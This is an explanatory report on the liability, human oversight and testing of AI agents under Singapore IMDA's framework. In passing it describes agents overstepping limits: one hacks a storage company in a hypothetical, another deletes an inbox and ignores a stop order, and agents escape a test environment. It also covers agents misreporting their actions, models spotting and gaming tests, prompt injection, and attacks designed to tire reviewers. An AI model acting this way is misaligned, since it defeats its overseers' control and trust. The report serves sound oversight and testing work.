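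If the tool had worked and the model had picked the wrong account, the shop's case would be much harder to prove. No single line of code would have caused the error, and the reasons the model gave might not accurately explain its choice. Some members of the working group thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to pinpoint what had gone wrong inside a model. Others replied that courts already deal with difficult evidence and can adapt.

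### Cases the courts have yet to decide

No court appears to have ruled directly on who pays when an AI agent causes a loss, according to Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*. The closest Singaporean case is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which concerned trading software that followed fixed rules. After a failure at a cryptocurrency exchange, the software made trades at about 250 times the market rate. The majority held the trades binding because the programmer of the winning side's software had not known of any mistake when writing it. One judge would instead have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the trades as an error.

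Neither approach transfers easily to agents. A programmer can't have had a view about a deal that an agent later devised on its own, and businesses would find it hard to rely on agents' deals if courts could undo any that looked unreasonable. Until a court decides, a deployer whose agent agrees to a bad price can't assume it can cancel the sale.

IMDA's working group also discussed a harder, invented case. Alice asks her personal agent to sign her up at midnight for a popular class. The agent can't get her details because her cloud storage is down for maintenance, so it hacks into the storage company and exposes other customers' files. It has instructions to ask before any high-impact action, but its recorded reasoning shows it went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

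The model developer, the company that sold the agent and Alice might all have taken reasonable care. Negligence law generally requires only that the type of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it happened, but a court might consider hacking too far removed from booking a class. Some members argued that everyone involved knows agents behave unpredictably and should be treated as having accepted that risk. If a court rejected that argument, the storage company and its customers might have to bear their own losses.

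One alternative is strict liability, which requires compensation without proof of fault. A designated company could pay the victims first and then recover shares from the others according to how much each controlled, so victims would not have to trace the fault through several companies' systems. Opponents in the group worried that open-ended liability would discourage businesses from offering agents, and that careful companies would pay as much as careless ones. A compromise would apply strict liability only to high-risk uses, or cap the compensation. The group did not recommend any of these options.

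### Is it fair to hold deployers accountable?

The deployer often understands the technology least. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that deployers tend to be smaller and less technically capable than developers. They can't inspect the model, and its developer may change it without their agreement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that whoever controls the part that failed should be liable, and that owning the finished system doesn't by itself make a company responsible for parts it can't control.

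The main reply is that the deployer chooses the task. The shop knows, as OpenAI doesn't, that its agent sends refunds unattended. Without any access to the model, the shop can cap the payments, require approval or decide against using an agent. Members of IMDA's working group similarly thought that a deployer's choice of use could itself fall below the standard of care. The shop also benefits from the agent, whereas a customer waiting for a refund had no say in whether to use one.

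The freedom to decline is less useful when every supplier offers similar terms. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents they surveyed relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so switching suppliers may not change the underlying model or make it easier to inspect. A company whose competitors all use agents may also be at a disadvantage if it doesn't use them.

These arguments support making the deployer answer to the people its agent harms, but not making it bear the whole cost in the end. It is fair to expect the shop to repay its customers and then recover from the tool provider the part of the loss that the provider caused. Liability caps, the lack of a direct contract and the difficulty of proof make that recovery harder, and better guidance for deployers won't remove these obstacles. The working group suggested studying simpler dispute procedures, record-keeping requirements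 and legal presumptions that would make fault easier to prove. Record-keeping may be the easiest place to start. Without a log of its agent's tool calls, a shop may be unable to show even that the wrong account number came from the tool.

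## Requiring human approval and keeping it effective

A company that is responsible for its agent's actions needs a way to stop a wrong action before it takes effect. IMDA recommends checkpoints, where the agent must wait until a person approves its next action. A checkpoint on refunds to unfamiliar accounts could have stopped most of the shop's $60,000 from being paid out over the weekend, provided someone was there to review them.

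Software outside the model should enforce the wait for human approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher whose only checkpoint was an instruction telling an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

### Which actions should wait

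Both versions of IMDA's framework list the same four kinds of action that may need human approval. High-stakes actions include editing sensitive data, making final decisions in fields such as healthcare or law, and anything that could make the organisation liable. Irreversible actions include permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments. Atypical actions depart from the agent's normal pattern, for example when it opens a database unrelated to its job or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Finally, users can set their own limits, such as a price above which the agent must ask before buying.

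Taken literally, the irreversible category covers nearly everything some agents do. The clinic's agent has the job of sending messages, and it would save the receptionist little work if she had to approve every reminder. The clinic could let reminders with fixed wording go out unreviewed and hold back any message that discusses a patient's health. The atypical category helps with actions nobody thought to list, but the software has to compare them with a record of normal behaviour, and a new agent doesn't have one yet.

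Yan found that using user-defined limits to fit approvals to each person can make them less effective. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided on every action individually blocked about 60% of the seven. Those who first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and accessing private data blocked only about 40%.

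The second group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, which a "never" rule would have settled in advance. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The experiment doesn't explain why they were more lenient than people who had set no rules. Nobody's real money or privacy was at stake, and some of the unrequested actions were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Still, a deployer should keep its own limits in place even when users set theirs.

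### What a request should look like

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear, without long logs or raw data. Version 1.5 adds that a request should make the risk plain and include useful details such as a confidence score. At the clinic, the receptionist would learn very little from a request to set booking 4471 to "cancelled". "Cancel Mrs Tan's scan on 3 March? The next free slot is in April" is also short, and it lets her see how cancelling would affect the patient.

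Many products fall well short of this. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, which gives the reviewer less information than any other common format. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those, the prompt didn't give users enough information to decide. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code the script contains to run. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 105, including some that also involved an uninformative prompt. Some users had switched the prompts off because they faced hundreds in a session.

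Approving or rejecting is enough for a simple action such as opening a database, but for a plan, IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit it before the agent starts. Some evidence suggests that people engage more with plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject many plans over taste rather than safety, so the gap doesn't prove that they catch more dangers. An agent can also depart from an approved plan, so its riskiest steps still need separate checkpoints.

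For high-risk actions, version 1.5 suggests requiring reviewers to give written reasons before they approve or reject. Covering both decisions matters because, if reviewers had to explain only rejections, approving would be the easier choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct the system's errors when a correction took extra effort.

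### How Tencent's CodeBuddy asks for permission

The Chinese technology company Tencent applies several of these ideas in CodeBuddy, a coding agent its engineers use to plan, write, test and deploy software. Its default permissions depend on the type of action:

| Action | Default rule | How long an approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Read files and list folders | No approval needed | Not applicable |
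| Edit files | Approval needed | The current session |
| Run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) | Approval needed | Permanently, for that project or command |
| Make network requests | Approval needed | Not specified |
| Use outside tools through MCP | Rules to allow, ask or deny | Depends on the rule; a newly connected server also needs a trust check |

Users and organisations can change the defaults for each project. They might let the agent make routine edits without approval in a prototype with no live passwords, but require more approvals in a project connected to a live product. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. In IMDA's example, it explains that a dense line of code will make a compressed backup of a database, save it under today's date and leave the original unchanged.

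In Tencent's CodeBuddy, approval for editing files expires after a session, while approval for a shell command can be permanent, even though a shell command can do far more damage. Tencent compensates by checking commands for signs of an attack, so the arrangement relies on that check recognising the danger. For example, if a developer has permanently approved fetching a web page and a later command also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

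Permanent approvals can be very broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule for shell commands, and many of those rules allowed almost any command. CodeBuddy's free access to files is also a weak point, because a project folder may contain passwords. The network checkpoint must then stop the agent from sending them out. Tencent's case study describes these safeguards but doesn't report how many harmful actions they stopped or how many approval requests Tencent's engineers receive.

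### Why people can't approve everything

Suppose the shop's agent makes 600 requests a day, and an employee needs 45 seconds to read and decide on each. Reviewing them all would take 7.5 hours, a full working day without breaks or time to investigate anything suspicious. Much of IMDA's framework depends on human oversight, but IMDA acknowledges that continuous oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. It proposes reserving approvals for significant actions and adding automated monitoring. If only one request in ten needed approval, the same employee could finish in 45 minutes, or spend up to 7.5 minutes on each. The other 540 would go ahead without human review, so the shop has to be confident that it chose the right 60 to check.

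In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) argues that asking for too many approvals can make a system less safe. Turan simulated a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a set number of requests and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 requests, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent every action to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of all actions. The percentages are weak evidence about real systems because the simulation assumed fatigue instead of measuring it and used weak screening software. The general pattern is still plausible, because each routine request uses up attention the reviewer may need for a dangerous one later.

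The shop's 600 requests are a security problem as well as a staffing one, because attackers can exploit reviewer fatigue. In the same simulation, a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones got past the tired reviewer 40% of the time when the system sent most routine actions for approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

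### How carefully people review

One reason approvals fail is automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system. Another is approval fatigue, where people stop reading requests closely after answering many similar ones. The two are hard to separate in practice because a long run of good requests both builds trust and wears people out.

In the largest experiment on people supervising agents, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

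Anthropic published these results to support replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so developers at work may be more careful, but that doesn't easily explain why the testers got worse as the session went on. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

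Anthropic's usage data support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. Most of those commands were probably safe, so a careful reviewer would have approved most of them too. The stronger evidence is that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

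Surveys suggest that many developers know they don't read permission requests closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. About 48% of survey respondents said they read the requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to save time.

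Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes may not review its actions as closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, 105 of whom said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Yet 61% of this group often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents.

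Reviewers may also become less attentive over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code in open-source projects during 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. But the reviewers who became more lenient also cut back most on comments, which looks more like fading attention.

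Other experiments have found much less automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%.

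The participants in both experiments made their own judgement before they saw the AI's. An employee approving an agent's request usually sees the agent's proposal first and has no answer of her own to compare it with. That difference may explain part of the gap. It also suggests that an easy safeguard for important decisions is to have the reviewer write down her own answer before she sees the agent's.

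People can also supervise an agent after it has acted. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in about 4% to 5% of turns but followed up with corrections after roughly 46% of prompts. Correcting an agent afterwards works well for code that a developer can rewrite, but it is too late once the shop has sent money to the wrong person.

### Checking the reviewers

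Since people's attention fades, IMDA advises deployers to audit human oversight regularly. Version 1.0 gave no further detail, but Version 1.5 names two indicators: the override rate, which is how often people reject or change an agent's actions, and their response time. A low override rate may mean reviewers are approving everything, and a very short response time may mean they aren't reading. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

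These indicators are cheap to collect and hard to interpret. If reviewers never reject a good request, the override rate is the share of requests that are bad multiplied by the share of bad ones that the reviewer catches. A rate of 2% could come from a reviewer who catches every one of the 2% that are bad. It could equally come from one who catches only a fifth when 10% are bad. With 600 requests a day, the two would look like this:

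| | Catches everything | Catches a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests per day | 12 | 60 |
| Rejected | 12 | 12 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Bad actions approved | 0 | 48 |
| Caught out of 50 planted errors | 50 | About 10 |

The last row shows how to tell them apart. Over a month, the shop could plant 50 requests it knows are wrong among the real ones and count how many the reviewer rejects. IMDA doesn't propose this, but *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) does. It calls the test "habituation testing" and specifies that the software must block the planted action even if the reviewer approves it. *Human review*, part of the guidance on auditing AI from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command was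 in effect a large test of this kind.

Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches ten of them might have a true catch rate from about 11% to 33%. With a 2% override rate, that would mean between 6% and 18% of the real requests are bad. Even that range is enough to rule out the careful reviewer in the table. The planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. If they are too obvious, the shop will overestimate its reviewers.

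Response times can mislead as well. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time between the submission of code and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, even as comments declined, probably because the code waited longer in a queue. A deployer should therefore measure response time from when the reviewer opens the request. Even then, an expert may spot a problem in seconds, while a distracted reviewer may leave the request open for an hour without reading it. Looking for unusual reviewers doesn't help if most of the team has stopped reading, because the unusual one may be the only person still reviewing properly.

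The ICO also recommends giving reviewers a manageable caseload and recording why they override a decision. The shop could then see whether its 12 daily rejections were for wrong accounts or just awkward wording.

### Reviewers who know what to look for

IMDA advises training reviewers to recognise common failures, such as inconsistent reasoning or reliance on an outdated policy. Version 1.5 adds that reviewers need enough expertise in the subject to judge the action. For example, someone who has an agent write software from a plain-language description may be unable to tell whether the code is sound. The clinic's receptionist can check a date, but a doctor has to decide whether a patient with chest pain can wait until Thursday.

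Even diligent reviewers can miss faults if they don't know what to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some than on others. Training therefore needs to teach reviewers which check reveals which fault. The shop might teach its staff to compare the refund account with the one in the original payment record, because a request with the wrong account number can otherwise look normal.

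Reviewers should be wary of the agent's own explanation. In version 1.5, IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning isn't like human reasoning and may not faithfully explain its actions, and that a humanlike design may influence reviewers. If the agent writes in a refund request that the customer confirmed a new account, the employee should check the customer's message. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its automated checker because the agent might produce persuasive excuses for a bad action. The checker performed worse when it could read the agent's messages and tool outputs. People may be persuaded in the same way, although that test didn't involve them. Written reasoning is also easy to ignore, and 42% of those surveyed by Salerno and colleagues sometimes skip it or stop reading early.

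X0PA, a company that sells recruitment software, teaches recruiters to recognise cases its agents may handle poorly and to assess those candidates themselves. The agents may misread an unusual career path, and their assessments are less certain for candidates with little recorded history. Interview agents may miss a candidate's communication style or details specific to the field. Recruiters and hiring managers must also approve the shortlist and the final selection. The software gives them matching scores and the reasons for its ranking. They can override the software and send feedback, which X0PA may use to improve the system.

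Approving a shortlist is a limited safeguard. If an agent ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, nobody has reviewed the decision to pass over the other 480. Those 480 may well include someone with an unusual career path, whom the agent is most likely to misjudge. X0PA could address this by having recruiters also read a random sample of low-ranked applications.

The ICO found that most employers thought automated recruitment tools merely supported their decisions, but the evidence it saw indicated that they were using the tools to make decisions without meaningful human involvement. IMDA's account of X0PA doesn't include how often recruiters overrule the agents, so it can't show whether X0PA's customers are more meaningfully involved.

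### When nobody is available to approve

Version 1.5 recommends denying an action by default when the approval process fails, either because the human supervisor is unreachable or because the agent attempts a new kind of action for which the deployer has no approval policy. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, stops the agent once its automated check has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in total, and asks the user what to do. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, Claude Code ends the run.

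The rule is clearly right for refunds, because the shop's customers would rather wait until Monday than have their money go to strangers. But denying an action isn't always safe. If the clinic's agent needs approval to forward a message about chest pain and nobody answers, the patient waits. The clinic should name a second approver and decide in advance on a few actions the agent can take without approval in an emergency, such as alerting the doctor on call.

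Denied requests also pile up. If 400 refunds are waiting on Monday morning, an employee who spends 45 seconds on each will need five hours, and people stop reading under those conditions. The shop could split the work among several people, or let software approve refunds going to the account that made the original payment and leave the rest for a person.

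## Testing agents before deployment

Human reviewers miss some of an agent's mistakes, so it helps if the agent makes few. IMDA advises organisations to test agents before release to find out whether the agents and the controls around them work as expected. The usual methods still apply, such as testing software components separately and then together, and scoring a chatbot's answers to representative questions. Agents need further tests because they act on their mistakes. An agent that confuses two dates may cancel a patient's scan, not just give her wrong information as a chatbot would.

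### What to test

IMDA suggests four aspects to test, which could look like this at the clinic:

| Aspect | Question | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Task execution | Does the agent complete the task accurately? | A patient asks to move a check-up, and the calendar then shows one booking, on the new day |
| Policy compliance | Does it follow the SOP and ask for approval when it should? | It passes a message about chest pain to a doctor instead of offering a slot next week |
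| Tool calling | Does it call the right tools in the right order, with the right inputs and permissions? | It finds a free slot before cancelling the old booking, and never opens the patient's diagnosis |
| Robustness | Does it cope with errors and unusual cases? | The calendar stops responding halfway through, and the patient still ends up with exactly one booking |

The January text of the framework already listed accuracy, policy adherence and tool use as things to test. Only accuracy is about the result. The others depend on what the agent did along the way, so IMDA recommends testing the whole workflow, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The Australian agent that removed someone from a gym waitlist might have passed a test that checked only whether its user got into the class.

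*Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, from Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI), describes an exercise that assessed separately whether agents completed tasks correctly and whether they handled data safely. Each task took several steps, and half involved more than one Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. The testers looked for leaks in which an agent failed to see that information such as a password is sensitive in itself, sent internal notes to an outsider, or misunderstood the organisation's policy on what counts as sensitive. None of the three agents tested handled every scenario both correctly and safely. Agents that completed a task had often opened information they didn't need or sent it to someone who shouldn't have received it, so a high completion rate did not show that an agent handled data carefully.

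Organisations that use several agents should test them both individually and together. Testing them together can reveal whether agents compete with one another, or how the others behave when an attacker takes over one of them. For example, a clinic that uses one agent to read patients' requests and another to change bookings could send the first a malicious message and see what the second does. Testing the second agent alone on well-formed requests would not show how it responds when the first is compromised.

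IMDA also wants the test environment to mirror the live one as closely as possible, with tools and outside services that behave as they will in use. But an untested agent shouldn't have tools that affect the real world. The clinic could give its agent a copy of the calendar filled with invented patients, and an email server that stores messages without sending them. The test environment shouldn't share passwords or a network with the live system, since an agent may escape it, as OpenAI's did in July.

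### What 300 clean runs establish

An agent can handle the same request well nine times and badly the tenth. IMDA therefore recommends testing at scale and running each test several times, sometimes with small changes to the input, to catch unlikely behaviour that would do serious harm.

If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others, its chance of completing *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 runs, that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.99%. An agent with a higher failure rate would complete all 300 runs without a failure less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 0.99% the 95% upper limit on the failure rate when a test of 300 runs finds no failures. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out any rate below the limit with the same confidence.

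| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

When an agent passes every test, dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of the highest failure rate still compatible with that result. If the clinic's agent handles 10,000 messages a month, a perfect score on 300 tests is compatible with up to about 100 failures a month. That may be fine if a failure means an awkward reply. But if it means sending a patient's records to a stranger, the clinic might tolerate no more than one such failure in 10,000 messages, and it would need about 30,000 clean runs to show that the agent meets that standard. It would have to repeat those runs whenever it changed the model.

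For harms that rare and serious, it takes less work to put the limit in software and test the software directly. A tester can submit a forbidden email to the clinic's rule without involving the agent. Ordinary code always gives the same answer to the same input, so the tester has to cover the different kinds of input but doesn't need to repeat each one hundreds of times.

The calculation depends on the runs being independent, which they may not be. Suppose the clinic writes 30 scenarios and runs each ten times, for 300 runs in total. If the agent always fails on some kinds of request and never on others, the repeats add nothing. The clinic has then learned about as much as it would from 30 runs, which leaves an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate. IMDA asks for repeated runs, which show whether the agent is consistent on a given request, as well as varied requests, which are needed to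 find the kinds it can't handle.

The bigger assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Clinic staff might write test messages in tidy English, while patients mix English with Malay, Mandarin or Tamil and ask for two things at once. The 1% limit applies only to messages like those in the test. For this reason, national AI safety institutes have run joint testing exercises in their different languages. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* covers the third of these exercises, which tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The clinic would get better tests from real messages sent before the agent's release, with personal details removed, than from invented ones.

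Attackers choose the inputs most likely to make an agent fail, and they can keep trying. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests therefore does not show how secure the agent is. Security needs separate tests by people who are trying to break the agent.

### Who marks the test

A single test run can produce pages of tool calls and reasoning, so most teams can't read through 300 of them to decide which passed. IMDA suggests different methods for different parts of the record. Software can check structured tool calls, for example by confirming that the agent searched for a slot before it cancelled anything and that the booking number belonged to the right patient. People or language models can assess the agent's free-text reasoning. The run also needs to be assessed as a whole, because a pattern across several steps may be a problem even when each step looks acceptable. Companies increasingly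 have models or other agents do this, with people reviewing some of the results.

Model graders make mistakes. They tend to favour longer answers and text that resembles their own output, and they may interpret a vague criterion differently from a person. Such differences in interpretation arose in Singapore AISI's data-leakage exercise, and more detailed criteria helped. For example, "Did the agent send a diagnosis to anyone except the patient?" leaves much less to the grader's interpretation than "Did the agent handle data safely?"

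The same exercise found two other problems. Agents sometimes gave accounts of their actions that didn't match what they had done, so a grader that read only the final message could pass a run that had failed. The clinic should check the calendar instead of accepting the agent's statement that it moved the booking. The testers had also used language models to play the human users, and these sometimes began to act as the assistant. If a simulated patient starts offering appointment times to the clinic, the run can't be used as evidence, even if it gets a passing grade.

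A test with no reported failures is weaker evidence if the grader misses some. If the grader catches 80% of failures, 300 runs with none reported put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1.2% instead of 1%. If it catches only half, the limit is 2%, or 200 failures in 10,000 uses. The clinic can estimate the catch rate by mixing in known failures, much as the shop could plant wrong refunds to test its reviewers. It should include subtle failures too, since a grader that catches a deleted calendar may still miss an unnecessary look at a patient's file.

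### The trial of computer-use agents

The largest public test described in the framework was a trial of computer-use agents, which Google, CSA, GovTech and IMDA began in August 2025 and ran for about four months. CSA's *AI Agents* (2026) gives the official account of the trial's three uses.

In the first, an agent checked government websites for faults. It tested response times and search functions, and it found inactive pages, filler text and wrong web addresses that the testers had planted. Planting faults was good test design because the testers could check the agent's findings against a known answer.

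In the second, the agent did safety testing itself. It entered prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies into chatbots and recorded the replies. The testers based the prompts on real attempts to bypass chatbots' safeguards. They used real chatbots, some in a staging environment, which let them see whether the agent could cope with slow pages and usage limits, for example by refreshing a session. The agent handled different languages and formats well but had trouble copying longer replies accurately because it read them from screenshots. CSA concludes that agents can do this work reliably at large scale, though not without errors. Copying errors can distort the test results. For example, if the agent left out a warning at the end of a long reply, the chatbot would look less safe than it was.

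The third use was helping people apply for social assistance. CSA describes it as a success in guiding applicants and social workers through a complex process. IMDA's account in the framework adds that testers gave the agent relevant information mixed with personal details that the application didn't need, to see whether it would leave those details out. It included them in a significant number of cases.

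The agent's recorded reasoning suggested two causes. Sometimes it considered the extra details relevant, and sometimes it assumed that it had to include everything it had received. IMDA concludes that logging the reasoning at each step lets a deployer write more specific instructions. Such instructions should help with the second cause, which is a misunderstanding. For the first, withholding the details would be safer, because an instruction to include only relevant details still relies on the agent's judgment of relevance.

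The testers also looked for ways outside content could redirect the agent. The risk differed between the three uses. The safety-testing agent had to read replies from other companies' chatbots, so an attacker could set up a chatbot whose replies contained instructions. The agent sometimes followed such instructions to websites unrelated to its task. IMDA mentions remedies including a list of permitted websites and changes to the prompt, though prompt changes are a weaker safeguard.

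A deployer can't use "a significant number" or "some instances" to estimate how often its own agent would fail in the same way, because neither is a rate. The findings are still useful because one observed failure proves that the failure is possible. The tested agents date from 2025, and newer ones probably read screens better and resist more attacks. The test of unneeded personal details is worth repeating on any agent that fills in forms.

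### Testing data boundaries at City Developments

City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singapore property company, has an internal system that answers managers' questions about its business. Staff are permitted to see different data, and CDL identified data leakage between them as a key risk. Public test sets are of little use for testing this because, as IMDA notes in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), leakage depends on which sensitive data a particular application can access. CDL therefore needed a test built around its own accounts.

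Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, set up 28 pairings of seven user accounts with four domains of business data. Its testers logged in to accounts with restricted access and gradually steered conversations towards forbidden subjects. For example, someone cleared only for property data might eventually ask about a hotel's quarterly revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received, which helps to distinguish leaks from figures the language model has invented. If the restricted user gets the same revenue figure as the authorised one, the system has leaked it. If the figures differ, one may be invented.

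Knovel also tested whether the system's tendency to be helpful would lead it to reveal details of its own instructions and tools. An attacker could use these details to plan a better attack, even though they aren't business data.

The grid is a good model for other deployers because it makes gaps in the testing visible. It also shows how quickly the number of runs grows. Suppose a tester holds ten conversations for each forbidden pairing and sees no leak. Although the overall result may look strong, ten clean runs on any one pairing leave an upper limit of 26% on that pairing's leak rate, so the tests could miss a mistake in a single account's permissions. The tester can check for such mistakes with little effort by first querying the database directly, under each account, for data the account shouldn't see. If the database blocks these queries, the agent can't retrieve the data under that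 account however someone phrases the question, and the tester can use the conversations to test other routes, such as shared memory.

A test of boundaries should also include questions that users are allowed to ask, because a system can avoid leaks by refusing everything. IMDA's kit recommends checking whether safeguards have made an application too cautious. IMDA's framework describes Knovel's method but does not give the number of leaks found, so the case is more useful as an example of test design than as evidence of how well CDL's controls work.

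### The October 2026 starter kit

IMDA was already working on guidance for testing agents when it launched the framework in January, according to Computer Weekly. It released the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability on 14 October 2026. Chee reports that the kit had contributions from government agencies, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel.

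AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists four steps:

1. Identify the risks.
2. Design the tests.
3. Analyse the results and the logs.
4. Monitor the agent continuously and test it again.

The kit covers the tools an agent uses, the information it accesses and the decisions it makes before reaching a result. Testers also look for erroneous or unauthorised actions, and check whether the agent kept within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. For the clinic, testers would confirm that the agent sends the right reminders and attempt a forbidden email to see whether the rule blocks it.

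The new kit extends the one IMDA published in January for applications such as chatbots. Under the January kit, testers mainly judge an application's output and examine its components when the output falls short. When testing an agent, they must also judge the steps it takes, even if the output is perfect.

Both kits leave a lot to the deployer. The January kit has no universal pass mark, because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than one that answers general enquiries. Each organisation sets its own threshold before testing. The order matters because a team that has already seen a 3% failure rate may find reasons to accept it. The clinic could set a loose threshold for clumsy wording and a very strict one for disclosing records, and it would see straight away that 300 runs are too few to test the strict one.

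### Accredited testers

A small deployer may not have anyone who can design such tests. On the day IMDA released the kit, it also announced the first five firms accredited under the AI Tester Accreditation Programme: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary, runs the programme. It assesses each firm's technical competence, track record, finances and capacity to do the work. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

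Accreditation covers only the kinds of testing a firm has shown it can do. AsiaOne reports that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said this at the launch. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, whose criteria were published before the first firms were named, gives the January kit as an example of the guidelines used to validate a firm's technical services. A firm could meet that standard by testing chatbots well, so a deployer should ask whether its accreditation extends to agents, and ask to see how it has tested tool calls and permissions before.

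The foundation also excludes several risks from an assessment, including emergent risks, differences between deployments, problems in connecting to other companies' systems, and anything that changes after the test. These exclusions may be minor for a chatbot, but they cover much of what is likely to go wrong with an agent that uses outside tools and gets a new model every few months. The foundation is open about these limits and says that the organisation that hires the tester remains responsible for accepting the risk.

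### When a model recognises the test

All these tests depend on agents behaving the same way in real use as they do when tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities may go unnoticed before release. In Singapore AISI's data-leakage exercise, reviewers saw agents behave as if they knew they were in a simulation. The independent evaluator METR found that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

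Details in a test can easily reveal to the model that it is being tested. The clinic's copy of the calendar might have patients named Test One and Test Two, email addresses that can't exist, and no bookings before last Monday. These details are part of the model's input, and its training data may well include descriptions of similar tests.

An agent that notices it is being tested may still behave as it would in real use. One that misreads "next Friday" will probably do so whether or not it suspects a simulation, so a pass is still good evidence about this kind of mistake. Noticing the test matters more for behaviour that depends on restraint, such as following a rule that stands in the way of finishing a task, because an agent might show that restraint only when it suspects a test. An agent might also fail a test by taking a reckless action it would avoid in real use, because it has concluded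 that no real patient is involved.

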